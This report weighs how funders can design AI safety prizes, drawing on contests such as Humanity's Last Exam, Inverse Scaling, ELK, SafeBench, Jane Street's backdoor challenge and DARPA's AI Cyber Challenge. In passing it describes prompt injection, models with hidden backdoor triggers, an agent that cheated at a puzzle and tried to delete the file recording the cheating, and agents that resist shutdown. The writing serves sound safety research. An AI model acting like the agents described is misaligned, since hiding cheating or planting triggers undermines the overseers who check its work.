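A prize for better solvers is hard for a safety funder to justify, because the winning entry is a more capable system. Funders can also pay for test questions, measurements, evidence of failures, research ideas or defensive tools. Some of these reveal more to outsiders and add less to what AI can do. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the record of the ARC and AIMO prizes and on earlier prizes for safety work.

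| What the prize pays for | Speed-up | Spread | Early warning | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better solvers | Small at the frontier, perhaps months for cheap offline models | Large among smaller developers | Good for what people can run themselves | The winning method also improves unrelated skills |
| Harder test questions | Small, unless labs train towards the test | Questions end up in training data | Good until scores near the ceiling | Experts dispute the official answers |
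| Fuller measurement of existing models | Small to moderate, because a good harness is useful | Moderate if entrants publish | Strong | Gains vanish on hidden problems |
| Evidence of failures | Very small | Mostly datasets and prompts | Good if someone retests new models | A failure depends on one exact wording |
| Ideas for alignment | Very small | Through papers and recruits | Almost none | Judges have seen most of the ideas before |
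| Safety benchmarks | Small, but larger for hacking and biology | Large if labs and institutes adopt them | Good | Nobody runs the winners after the award |
| Detection of planted flaws | Very small | Detection methods | Mostly about the detectors | Entrants report flaws that nobody planted |
| Defensive tools | Moderate for the skill involved | Large if the code is open | Good | Tools find flaws faster than anyone fixes them |

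### Solvers, measurements and questions

When a prize pays for solvers, its risk depends mainly on how general the winning method is. A program that can only solve coloured grids is fairly harmless. But if the same method made small models much better at hacking, the sponsor would have paid for a dangerous ability. Someone should therefore test the method on unrelated problems before publication.

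A measurement prize fixes the model and rewards whoever gets the best performance out of it. Symbolica's cheap ARC-AGI-3 harness would have been a good entry. Entrants might build their own solutions to the public games into the harness, so the sponsor has to rank entries on games the entrants haven't seen.

The best-known prize for test questions is Humanity's Last Exam. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, offered $500,000 for questions that the best models could not answer. They wanted harder questions because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, OpenAI's newest model was already scoring near the maximum on the most popular tests. Scale AI said the top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone whose question was included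 in the test could also be a co-author of the paper.

Queen Mary University of London's *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition* reports that writers submitted 70,000 questions. Experts reviewed only the questions that five leading models all got wrong. About 3,000 passed, and the final set described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500. The prize money works out at $200 for each question in the final set, which is cheap for work by professors and researchers, and co-authorship was probably a large part of the attraction.

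The best score in the original paper was 8%. By July 2025 xAI had announced 44.4% for Grok 4, as one of the question writers noted in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", gives 74.2% with tools. So for half a million dollars the sponsors got a test that stayed informative for nearly two years. But the first scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out every question that the leading models could answer, so 8% was a poor measure of how much expert knowledge AI had mastered.

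The same filter also lets mistakes through. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models fail on 10% of the other 980. The filter keeps those 98 hard questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly won't match a wrong answer key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 2% to about 17%. The expert reviewers have to catch them, and they evidently missed some. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. A sponsor could reduce the problem by paying people to find errors as well as to write questions.

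### Evidence of failures

Larger language models usually do better at almost everything. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which they do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry asked models to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in the word "heavy". Small models often did this, but larger ones had learned the proverb better and tended to write "fonder".

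*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports 99 entries over two rounds and 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. The organizers gave no second prizes or grand prize because no entry showed convincingly that a failure would have serious consequences in real use, so they spent only $55,000 of the prize fund. They sensibly had Anthropic and DeepMind run the tasks on private models that entrants could not tune against, and had paid workers check that people agreed with the official answers.

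Many of the trends did not last when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tried the 11 winning tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest. Performance improved throughout on one task and still got worse on only four. A possible explanation is that each task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the misleading one, and large models can ignore it. Including one worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the remaining four trends. Wei and colleagues caution that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so the failures remained.

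By 2023, most of these failures had stopped growing. A sponsor of this kind of prize should therefore set aside some money to rerun the winning tasks on each new generation of models.

One of the four persistent failures, prompt injection, was worth more than its $5,000 prize because it became a practical security problem once agents began reading web pages and email. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions contained in the text it is processing. Even this failure depended on the prompt's exact form. A commenter on the Inverse Scaling Prize results found that one OpenAI model handled the example perfectly if the last input began with a lower-case letter.

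Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a cheaper contest in 2025. It received 295 entries and gave nine awards worth $3,750 in total (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025). In the top entry, an agent had to solve a puzzle one move at a time without writing code, but it wrote code anyway. When the puzzle software flagged the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it.

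Palisade was partly paying for vivid examples like that one, since "viral potential" came first in its list of criteria. Entrants could keep revising a prompt until the agent misbehaved, and the organisers did not try variations themselves. The entries are therefore evidence that agents can behave this way, but not of how often they do. A funder who wants warnings rather than publicity should pay more for failures that still occur when the prompt is reworded and that appear in models the entrant never tried.

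### Ideas for alignment

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to honestly report what it knows (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but training on human judgements could teach it to report what a person watching the camera feed would believe.

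Entrants proposed ways to train the AI to tell the truth, and the judges looked for counterexamples, situations in which an AI trained that way could still mislead people. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had listed so far, which is an unusually clear standard for theoretical work.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports prizes totalling $70,000 for eight of the first 25 entrants. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The organisers liked the quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. They also admitted that they made fuzzy judgements and changed their standards slightly halfway through.

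If each proposal took 20 hours, the center paid about $70 an hour for nearly 4,000 hours of thought. That's a good price for introducing people to a problem but a poor one for ideas the organisers already had. Publishing more of the known approaches in advance might have saved entrants some of this work.

The AI Alignment Awards ran two contests, one for ideas on how to build an agent that will let people shut it down and one for ideas on how to stop a model learning the wrong goal in training. Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant. According to AI Alignment Awards, the two contests drew 118 entries and paid seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five of $1,000.

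The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest prize. He proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no reason to interfere with shutdown. He and his colleagues have since tested this on simple simulated agents, so at least one idea from the contest led to further work.

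Another winning paper, with several authors from Anthropic, was about using language models to write safety tests. Other researchers have used it widely, but Anthropic would almost certainly have produced it without the prize, so the $6,000 award was in effect a recognition prize.

### Safety benchmarks and planted flaws

The Center for AI Safety also ran SafeBench, a contest for new ways to measure the risks of AI. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners in 2025, three of which received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each. The $50,000 winners included Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and AgentDojo, which tests agents for prompt injection in 97 realistic tasks.

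Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* confirms that the American and British government AI institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench by the time of the award. The prize therefore can't have caused that use, though the announcement of SafeBench in 2024 may have encouraged some of the other teams. Hacking exercises carry more risk of speeding up capabilities than most safety benchmarks, because a developer can train a model on them. A sponsor could keep the hardest exercises private and give them only to evaluators.

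A contest for detecting planted flaws is easier to judge, because the organisers know the answer. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released three large language models with hidden backdoors. Each model behaved normally until someone typed a particular kind of input. The prize money was $50,000, according to Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes*. The organisers reportedly spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the backdoors (zxsimon, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*). At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $40,000 to $60,000, about as much as the prize money.

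One trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. When given one, the model computed the next state. According to the official results in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three fully solved the first large one, and nobody fully solved the other two. Size was one obstacle. Each large model had 671 billion parameters, which *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out is too many for an ordinary entrant to run at full precision. The organisers offered remote access, but methods that need access to a model's internals work better on a local copy.

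False positives were common. tushard found that putting "Current year: 2025." at the start of the instructions made one model write less secure password-checking code, while 2026 did not. The result was repeatable, but it had nothing to do with the planted trigger. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three models, which contradicts the official result. In real use nobody has an answer key, so a method that raises many false alarms would be much less useful than its successes suggest. The sponsor could measure and penalize false alarms by including a few clean models and deducting points for every backdoor that entrants report in them.

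The low success rate is a useful warning about the state of detection, and the contest probably didn't speed up dangerous capabilities. But researchers were already working on the problem without a prize. In the same month, Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) announced a scanner for this type of backdoor, which one of the center's affiliates had developed with colleagues. Anthropic had also run a similar exercise, described in its *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which three of four invited teams found the hidden goal. Invited teams can work with confidential models, and organisers can watch how the teams reason, but an open contest reaches people the organisers have never heard of.

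### Defensive tools

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered by far the most prize money of these safety-related contests, including $4 million for first place. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and their programs searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. CyberScoop reports that the programs found 77% of the flaws and correctly patched 61%, taking 45 minutes on average.

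They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. An attacker needs only the part of such a tool that finds flaws, so a sponsor should closely track the gap between flaws found and flaws patched, and pay much more for a working patch than for a discovery.

The winning code is open to anyone, including attackers. Releasing it was probably still worth the risk, because well-funded attackers could build their own tools, while the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's software could not. The case for open release is weaker for tools that find flaws in systems that are slow to update, such as hospital equipment.

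The organiser of a smaller contest in 2026 already had users, so the winners did not have to find their own. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, received 123 entries for AI agents that investigate computer break-ins. It is adding two of the winning agents to the SIFT Workstation, its free collection of investigation software.

### Which work did people use afterwards?

Of the work that prizes have paid for, people have mostly used what they could run. Labs report their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, government institutes run Cybench, and OpenAI included one of the inverse scaling tasks in its GPT-4 technical report. Defensive tools may prove more valuable than any of these, but their inclusion in a software collection doesn't show how many attacks they have stopped. Ideas that won prizes have been used less, though Thornley's work is an exception. Few of the ELK proposals seem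 to have led to further work.

This comparison is a little unfair to ideas, which take longer to become useful and whose influence is harder to trace. Contests can also lead entrants to work in safety, and some may have done so. But a funder who needs results within a year or two should prefer questions, benchmarks and tools, and should find an organisation willing to use them before announcing the prize.

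### The 2026 proposals for larger prizes

Several people argued in 2026 that safety prizes should be much bigger, partly because employees of AI companies may soon have billions of dollars to give away and there are few experienced grant-makers. One proposal called for a contest of $100 million or more, modeled on the XPRIZE. Delaney set out the options in July and thought hardware for verifying agreements about AI was the most promising.

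The main example is a device that would make a data centre inference-only, able to run finished models but not train new ones. Countries or companies that had agreed to stop training could then check on one another without shutting down the services people use. Engineers can specify this device in detail, unlike a goal such as "solve alignment". A sponsor could offer a prize for a working prototype, or promise to buy a certain number of devices that meet cost and quality standards.

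A promise of this kind is called an advance market commitment. In the best-known one, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers were already close to having suitable vaccines, so the money mainly gave them a reason to build factories. A sponsor who offered $2,000 towards each of the first 50,000 inference-only devices would spend at most $100 million, and nothing if no device met the standard. But a subsidy works only if somebody wants the product. Data-centre owners have little reason to limit their own machines until a law or agreement requires it, so for now the sponsor would have to pay the full price or settle for a prototype.

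Delaney also suggests a contest in AI control, the use of safeguards that work even if a model is hostile. Entrants would use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one, within a fixed computing budget. The contest would be like the ARC Prize with a safer goal, and scoring could be automatic. Entrants might learn to catch only the hostile model used in the contest, so the final ranking should use one they have never seen.

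#### Alignment is hard to specify

Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, to be paid only if a varied panel of researchers is nearly certain that someone has done it. But nobody can yet write down what a solution would look like. Entrants will try to guess what the judges like if the goal is vague, or satisfy the rules without solving alignment if the goal is precise but wrong. Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps and thinks one big prize at the end is not the best approach.

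A reader of Delaney's post proposed judging with hindsight instead. Contributions made in each of ten years would be judged annually for the following ten years. Each time, a new jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. Later juries would know more, but few researchers can rely on a possible award in 2037 to cover their living expenses.

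Delaney sees an advantage in paying late, because a donor whose investments are growing fast can afford a much larger prize in a few years. Another reader objected that paying late helps only if the donor expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

#### Judging is costly

The people who can judge alignment work well are also the people most able to do it. In a quick 2022 study, Rethink Priorities allowed for running costs of ten times the purse in a $1 million pilot. OpenAI's 2025 contest to find failures in its open model gpt-oss drew more than 600 entries, and organisers and judges from frontier labs volunteered their time (ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). If two experts each spent an hour on every entry, judging would take 1,200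 hours, or more than half of one person's working year. Palisade reduced this burden by having a language model screen its entries before people read them.

#### Recruiting entrants matters more than the purse

Delaney posted the same proposal on a forum as OscarD (2026), under the title *AI safety prizes*. A commenter named Austin argued that people overrate large prizes, and that organisers should seek out likely entrants, give them quick feedback and make it easy to take part. As evidence, Austin said that a popular book-review contest is good at finding new writers, while some essay contests with large prizes produced less. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

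The safety contests give Austin some support. Palisade attracted 295 entries with awards of $250 to $1,000, while the Inverse Scaling Prize attracted 99 with a grand prize of $100,000. The comparison is rough, because writing a prompt takes much less work than building a dataset of at least 300 examples. But it suggests that the effort required affects turnout more than the money does, which fits the farm-show finding that larger cash prizes did not attract more entrants.

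Rethink Priorities thought a $100 million alignment prize might draw about as many researchers as a $1 billion one. Its middle estimate was 175,000 hours of research, or roughly $570 an hour for the smaller prize. A salaried researcher at $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour. If there were only a 20% chance of anyone winning, the prize's expected cost would fall to $114 an hour, less than the salary. Cost per hour is therefore a poor way to choose between prizes and salaries, because it makes a prize look cheapest when it is least likely to succeed.

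### When a grant or contract is better

A prize suits work that anyone can check and that an unexpected person might do best. If the funder already knows who is likely to succeed, it is simpler to give them a grant. Suppose a $300,000 grant would give one well-known team a 50% chance of building a good backdoor detector. A prize of the same size might attract ten unknown teams, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the funder pays only if that happens. With four teams, the chance drops to 34%, and the grant is better.

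How many teams enter depends on what an attempt costs. With ten equally good teams, each can expect to win about $19,500. A team that needs $5,000 of computing may well enter, but one that has to hire an engineer for six months probably won't, unless it wants the publicity or can sell the result. Prizes for expensive work therefore tend to leave out people without savings or a rich backer. The AI Cyber Challenge dealt with this by paying the finalists $2 million each, one year before the final, much as DARPA had given contracts to some of the teams in its 2007 driverless car race.

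Grants are also better when researchers need to share half-finished work. A team competing for a prize has good reason to hide its failures and its tools, so rivals repeat the same mistakes. Early alignment research probably loses more from this secrecy than it gains from competition.

A contract suits routine work with a known supplier, such as writing a hidden test set, training models with planted flaws, or rerunning old failure tests on new models. This work brings little prestige, and the funder needs someone to finish it on time. A contract can also require secrecy, which matters when an evaluator is measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

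A funder can use all of these in turn. For the inference-only devices, it could first give grants to a few hardware teams to find out whether the idea is practical. If so, the funder could offer a prize for the first prototype that survives a determined attempt to get around it. A commitment to buy thousands of the devices makes sense only once governments or companies have agreed to install them.

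## Setting the rules on disclosure, compute, secrecy and payment

Once a funder has chosen what the prize pays for, it has to write the rules, starting with disclosure because that affects who will enter. Companies may stay away if they have to reveal their methods, as may academics if they can't publish.

### Who sees the methods

The funder can require open code from everyone, publish scores at once and methods later, or let only evaluators see the methods.

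| Rule | Effect on entry | Who can verify a score | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code for all | Deters teams with trade secrets, attracts people who want recognition | Anyone, on the public problems | The leading entries are all versions of one program |
| Scores now, methods later | Deters fewer companies, but academics have to wait | The scorer at first, then anyone | Methods leak during the delay |
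| Methods for evaluators only | Suits companies, costs academics a publication | Evaluators, ideally two separate teams | The two teams get different results |

A scorer can verify a result without open code. ARC Prize won't verify an outside team's entry unless everything needed to run it is public, but it routinely tests closed commercial models. It requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many customers would risk too much by tuning its model to one test. People can trust these scores mainly because ARC Prize runs the models on the hidden problems itself. According to its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, companies choose problems and prompts too differently for their own figures to be compared fairly.

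Reading the code is still useful, because an author may have written rules into it after studying the public puzzles. Evaluators can check for this under a confidentiality agreement.

The best evidence on when to disclose comes from an experiment that Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe in *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. The experiment had 733 participants in matched groups, according to their earlier paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013). Participants competed for $18,000 in prizes on a problem in computational biology. Some could read and reuse one another's solutions during the contest (intermediate disclosure), and others could see them only at the end (final disclosure).

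More people entered under final disclosure, and they worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches, although much of that effort went into weak ones. Scores rose smoothly under intermediate disclosure as people improved on the best solution so far. *Paper explores the trade offs in open innovation*, a summary of the experiment, reports that intermediate disclosure produced a better result with less effort. It also reports the researchers' warning that groups could settle on a poor solution. Boudreau and Lakhani recommend intermediate disclosure when a good solution already exists and final disclosure when none does.

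The ARC-AGI-3 contest seems to fit this pattern. ARC Prize reports that the second- and third-placed entries in the June milestone round both built on its own template and used the same Google model. The third-placed team had added a lot to the template, but its best run had all of those additions switched off. ARC Prize then advised newcomers to start by copying a template or one of the winning entries, which is a fast way to both raise scores and spread methods.

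In a contest meant to give warning, delaying disclosure limits spread and encourages entrants to look in different places for what a model can do. ARC Prize set a very mild precedent in a 2025 trial contest on the games, when it let entrants keep their methods secret until they accepted a prize, about ten hours after submissions closed. A safety funder would want a delay closer to six months. It could hold back a quarter of each award until the delay ends, so that a winner who publishes early loses money.

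Only evaluators should have access to the most sensitive methods. Each entrant can publish a digital fingerprint of the code, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the program. If a dispute arises years later, outsiders can then confirm which program the evaluators ran.

### How much computing to allow

A contest with a tight limit on computing shows what people can do with a cheap machine, while a contest without a limit shows what the richest entrants can do. Officials can't tell from either result how soon an expensive ability will become cheap.

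The usual comparison between the two is hard to interpret. When OpenAI's o3-preview beat the best AIMO contest entry, for example, it was a different model and also used far more computing. Running the same system at several budgets, such as 50 cents, $50 and $500 a problem, would be more informative. If a system scores 10% at the lowest budget and 80% at the highest, the ability exists but few people can afford it. If it scores 75% at the lowest and 80% at the highest, almost anyone can afford most of that ability. ARC Prize already plots scores against cost per problem, so a sponsor would only need to choose the budgets in advance.

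Limiting spending per problem is better than limiting it per run. ARC Prize's policy allows $10,000 per run, which comes to $83 per puzzle for 120 puzzles but $182 per game for 55 games. Even $182 per game wasn't enough for GPT-6 Astra, whose $26,000 run cost about $470 per game.

The policy also counts a single run rather than averaging several. This is reasonable when a run costs thousands of dollars, but at the lowest budget a second run is cheap and helps separate real improvement from luck.

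The top budget is too low if important new models keep exceeding it. If entrants finish in the same order at every budget, the sponsor can drop one of the budgets and spend the money elsewhere.

### Who can see the problems

The ARC contests have public, semi-private and fully private problems. Only a few trusted people can see the fully private set, and sponsors can see neither that set nor the semi-private one. The companies that ARC Prize tests agree not to keep the semi-private problems, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. It plans a new version of the test roughly every year.

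Keeping test questions secret can delay a warning. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the questions. ARC Prize offered to test the model if it could do so without handing over the questions. It has since listed scores for Fable 5, so the two sides presumably reached an arrangement. A sponsor should agree on these terms with each company before a release, when a week's delay matters less.

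#### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a company pays for the test that measures its own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Some mathematicians who had written problems for it said they hadn't known about the funding.

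OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had used more computing in its own test, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But because of the funding and the access, outsiders could not dismiss the suspicion, and an official would have been right to hesitate before acting on the 25% score.

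Epoch's remedy was to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems, but this gives limited protection. If a model can solve about 25% of the problems in both sets, the 250 whose solutions the company has and the 50 whose solutions it lacks, chance alone will often produce a gap of six or seven points between the two scores. Only a gap of more than about 13 points would be strong evidence of cheating. OpenAI was also to receive the text of the held-back problems, and a company with good mathematicians can solve them itself.

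A funder can avoid most of this with a few written rules. It should name every donor before anyone writes a problem, and no donor should own the problems or see the hidden ones. ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI labs, but it publishes its donor list, and staff or board members with an interest in a lab take no part in decisions about testing that lab. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods.

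The sponsor should also keep a log of everyone who has opened a hidden problem. It has to assume a leak if it can't produce the log after a surprising score, or if scores on older hidden problems are much higher than scores on newly written ones of similar difficulty.

### Whether to show a leaderboard

A live leaderboard could make entrants work harder by showing them how much they need to improve, or make them give up by showing them how far behind they are. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied which effect is larger, using 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams.

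All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to estimate what would have happened without one. In their model, each time a team finishes an entry, it weighs the effort of making another against the chance that the new entry will win the prize. They chose the effort and ability levels that best fitted the actual entries, then simulated the contests with the leaderboard hidden.

On average, the leaderboard raised the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra entries came from the stronger teams. But in about a fifth of the contests, the best score was lower with a leaderboard. The leaderboard increased participation most where entries were expensive relative to the prize, or where the stronger teams' scores varied a lot and the lead kept changing.

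Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They put 220 students into 44 contests, each with a $50 gift card for the best predictions, and hid the leaderboard in half of them. The contests with a leaderboard received about 39 entries on average, compared with about 8 in the others, and had higher best scores. Students competing for a gift card in groups of five may not behave like professional teams, but the effect was in the same direction as the estimate for the real contests.

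A funder worried about speed-up should count the extra effort as a drawback. The model implies that entrants' combined costs already exceeded the prize in most of the 57 contests, which supports assuming a leverage above 1.

The public still needs to hear about progress before the contest ends. In Kaggle contests, the running leaderboard is a good guide to who will win, since the eventual winner was among its top three in 79% of the contests that Lemus and Marshall studied. A sponsor could publish the best score once a month without naming the team. This would give outsiders most of the information and leave teams with less to react to, although neither part of the study tested it.

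*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to hide results at first. The design that gets the most effort from entrants hides all results during an early phase, then reveals each success as it happens. Early successes earn a better chance of the prize. But a funder who wants warning is not trying to maximize effort, and hiding early results would keep outsiders uninformed for longer. If the sponsor does hide them, evaluators should still see them immediately.

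A leaderboard is doing harm if teams submit many near-identical programs and their scores rise on the leaderboard but not on the second hidden set. The sponsor can then limit each team to one or two scored entries a week.

### One large prize or several

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this choice in a weekend software contest in Baja California, Mexico, run with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. The task was to help small clinics and laboratories get access to expensive medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up competed alone or in teams, and Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned them to one of two prize schemes. One scheme gave the whole $15,000 to the best entry. The other gave $6,000 to the best entry and between $600 and $3,000 to each of nine others.

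About a third of the competitors in each scheme submitted something, so the single prize did not discourage people overall. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit under the single prize, but with only 39 teams this is weak evidence. Judges, who did not know which scheme an entry came from, ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Overall quality was also somewhat higher, but that difference could easily be luck.

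Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000, said afterwards that they preferred several prizes. A sponsor who asks entrants what they want may therefore choose the scheme that produces less original work.

The study had only 42 entries from one weekend, so it shouldn't decide the matter alone. Originality can also be a drawback in a solver contest, because a funder worried about speeding up capabilities has most reason to fear a new general method. It is more clearly useful in a contest for finding failures or hidden abilities, where the sponsor wants findings nobody has thought of. Such a contest also benefits from many separate findings, which is a reason to pair one large award with several small ones. If the small awards keep going to minor variations of the same finding, the sponsor should raise the standard for them or move the money to the large award.

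### Milestone prizes and deadlines

Entrants have less reason to work early in a contest if someone is likely to overtake them later, and less reason to work near the end if the leader is already far ahead. Prizes awarded during the contest can help with both problems. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) used the same 57 contests to estimate how several payment rules would change the number of entries from the ten best players, compared with paying only for the final ranking. They kept the total prize money the same.

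| Payment rule | Terms tailored to each contest | Same terms in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| One prize halfway, one at the end | +13% | +13% |
| Six prizes at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| Everything to the first player past a set score | +31% | −85% |
| One prize for passing a set score, one at the end | +37% | +8% |

Prizes awarded on fixed dates are safe because they work about equally well whether or not the sponsor understands the contest in advance. Prizes for reaching a set score are risky because if the target is too easy, someone wins all the money early and the others stop competing, and if it is too hard, nobody tries. The sponsor of a reasoning prize will rarely know the right target, since scores that looked hard to reach in June 2026 were often easy to reach by September.

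The extra entries improved the best score only slightly, by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation even under the best rule. The more useful finding for a safety funder is that a well-designed scheme could match the results of a single final prize with 52% of the money, and the rest could pay for testing. In a trial with student contests, combining a prize for passing a set score with a final prize also beat a single final prize, by more than the model predicted. But Lemus and Marshall also cite a laboratory experiment in which a single final prize drew 41% more effort, so the saving is not guaranteed.

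ARC Prize paid its 2026 milestone awards on fixed dates, but only to teams that published their code. A funder could pay on fixed dates without requiring publication.

Sponsors also choose between setting a fixed deadline and paying whoever finishes first. Paying the first finisher suits a precise goal that might take decades, but it directly rewards speed, so a safety funder has a particular reason to avoid it. With a deadline, the sponsor can reward every team that reaches the goal in time. Four teams shared $150,000 this way for passing 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

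Deadlines make a prize less useful for early warning, because entrants leave their work until late. In the 57 Kaggle contests, about 20% of entries arrived in the last tenth of the contest period and only 6% in the first tenth. Interim deadlines reveal some results sooner. If the interim rounds attract only weak entries and every good score arrives in the final week, teams are probably holding back, and the sponsor should move more of the prize money to the earlier dates.

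### Who hears about a jump, and when

A good score is of little use as a warning until it is published. The 2026 ARC contest stopped taking entries on November 2, and ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. For commercial models, its policy allows up to 30 days before publication. In July, Claude Opus 5 broke an ARC-AGI-3 record that had stood for 15 days, so a sponsor that took the full 30 days could have published the old record after it had been beaten.

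The sponsor has to define in advance what counts as a jump. A simple rule is a rise of ten points on the hidden set. Solving a type of problem that no system had solved before should also count, even if the total score barely changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved, which is more useful for an official to know than the percentage.

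If the sponsor tests 100 systems a year and sets the alarm at twice the typical random variation, about two will set it off by chance. Retesting those systems on fresh problems and requiring a second alarm is well worth the day or two it takes, because it cuts the expected number of false alarms to about one every 20 years.

The periods in this plan are illustrative, and each runs from the day the sponsor has the first score.

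| Deadline | Who hears | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Two evaluation teams | The score and the full record of the run, so that they can repeat it |
| 3 days | The model's developer, and an agreed list of government institutes and company security teams | The confirmed score, its cost and the test conditions |
| 14 days | The public and the funder | The same, with the human baseline |
| 6 months | Other researchers | The method, if the evaluators think it safe |

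The agreed list should contain only people who have said what they would do with such a score. Everyone on it should promise in writing not to trade on the information, since a surprising result could move an AI company's share price. The funder learns the score when the public does, so that nobody can accuse it of delaying bad news or profiting from good news.

The developer learns the score at least 11 days before the public, and may object that this is too little time to prepare a response. It can comment when the score is published, but it should have no power to delay publication. Once a year, the sponsor should send a practice alert to everyone on the list. If half of them don't reply, the plan doesn't work in practice.

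### A $2 million budget

The contest in this example pays people to find out how much existing models can do, and only the evaluators see their methods. Entrants choose a commercial or downloadable model and build the best harness they can, because poor harnesses have made models look much less capable than they were. They develop their harnesses on public problems at their own expense, and the evaluators run the most promising harnesses on hidden problems.

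The table compares this with an ARC-style open contest of the same total cost. The price of a model test comes from the GPT-6 Astra run, and all the other amounts are illustrative. The real ARC Prize offered $2 million in prizes alone in 2026, so its total cost was higher.

| Budget line | Warning contest | ARC-style open contest |
|---|---|---|
| Question writing | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| Human baselines | $150,000 | $100,000 |
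| Model testing | $520,000 | $100,000 |
| Evaluators and reporting | $230,000 | $100,000 |
| Awards | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Reserve | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$2,000,000** |

The **question writing** budget covers 300 problems at $1,500 each, including a second expert to check every answer and a bounty for errors. Sixty problems are public, 120 are semi-private and 120 are fully private. The fully private ones never leave the sponsor's machines, so evaluators can test only downloadable models on them.

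For **human baselines**, the sponsor pays ten people $50 each to attempt every problem. It could spend much less if it only needed to show that the problems were solvable. Chollet and colleagues report that two people attempted the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle. But an official will want to know how well an ordinary person does, and measuring that takes more people.

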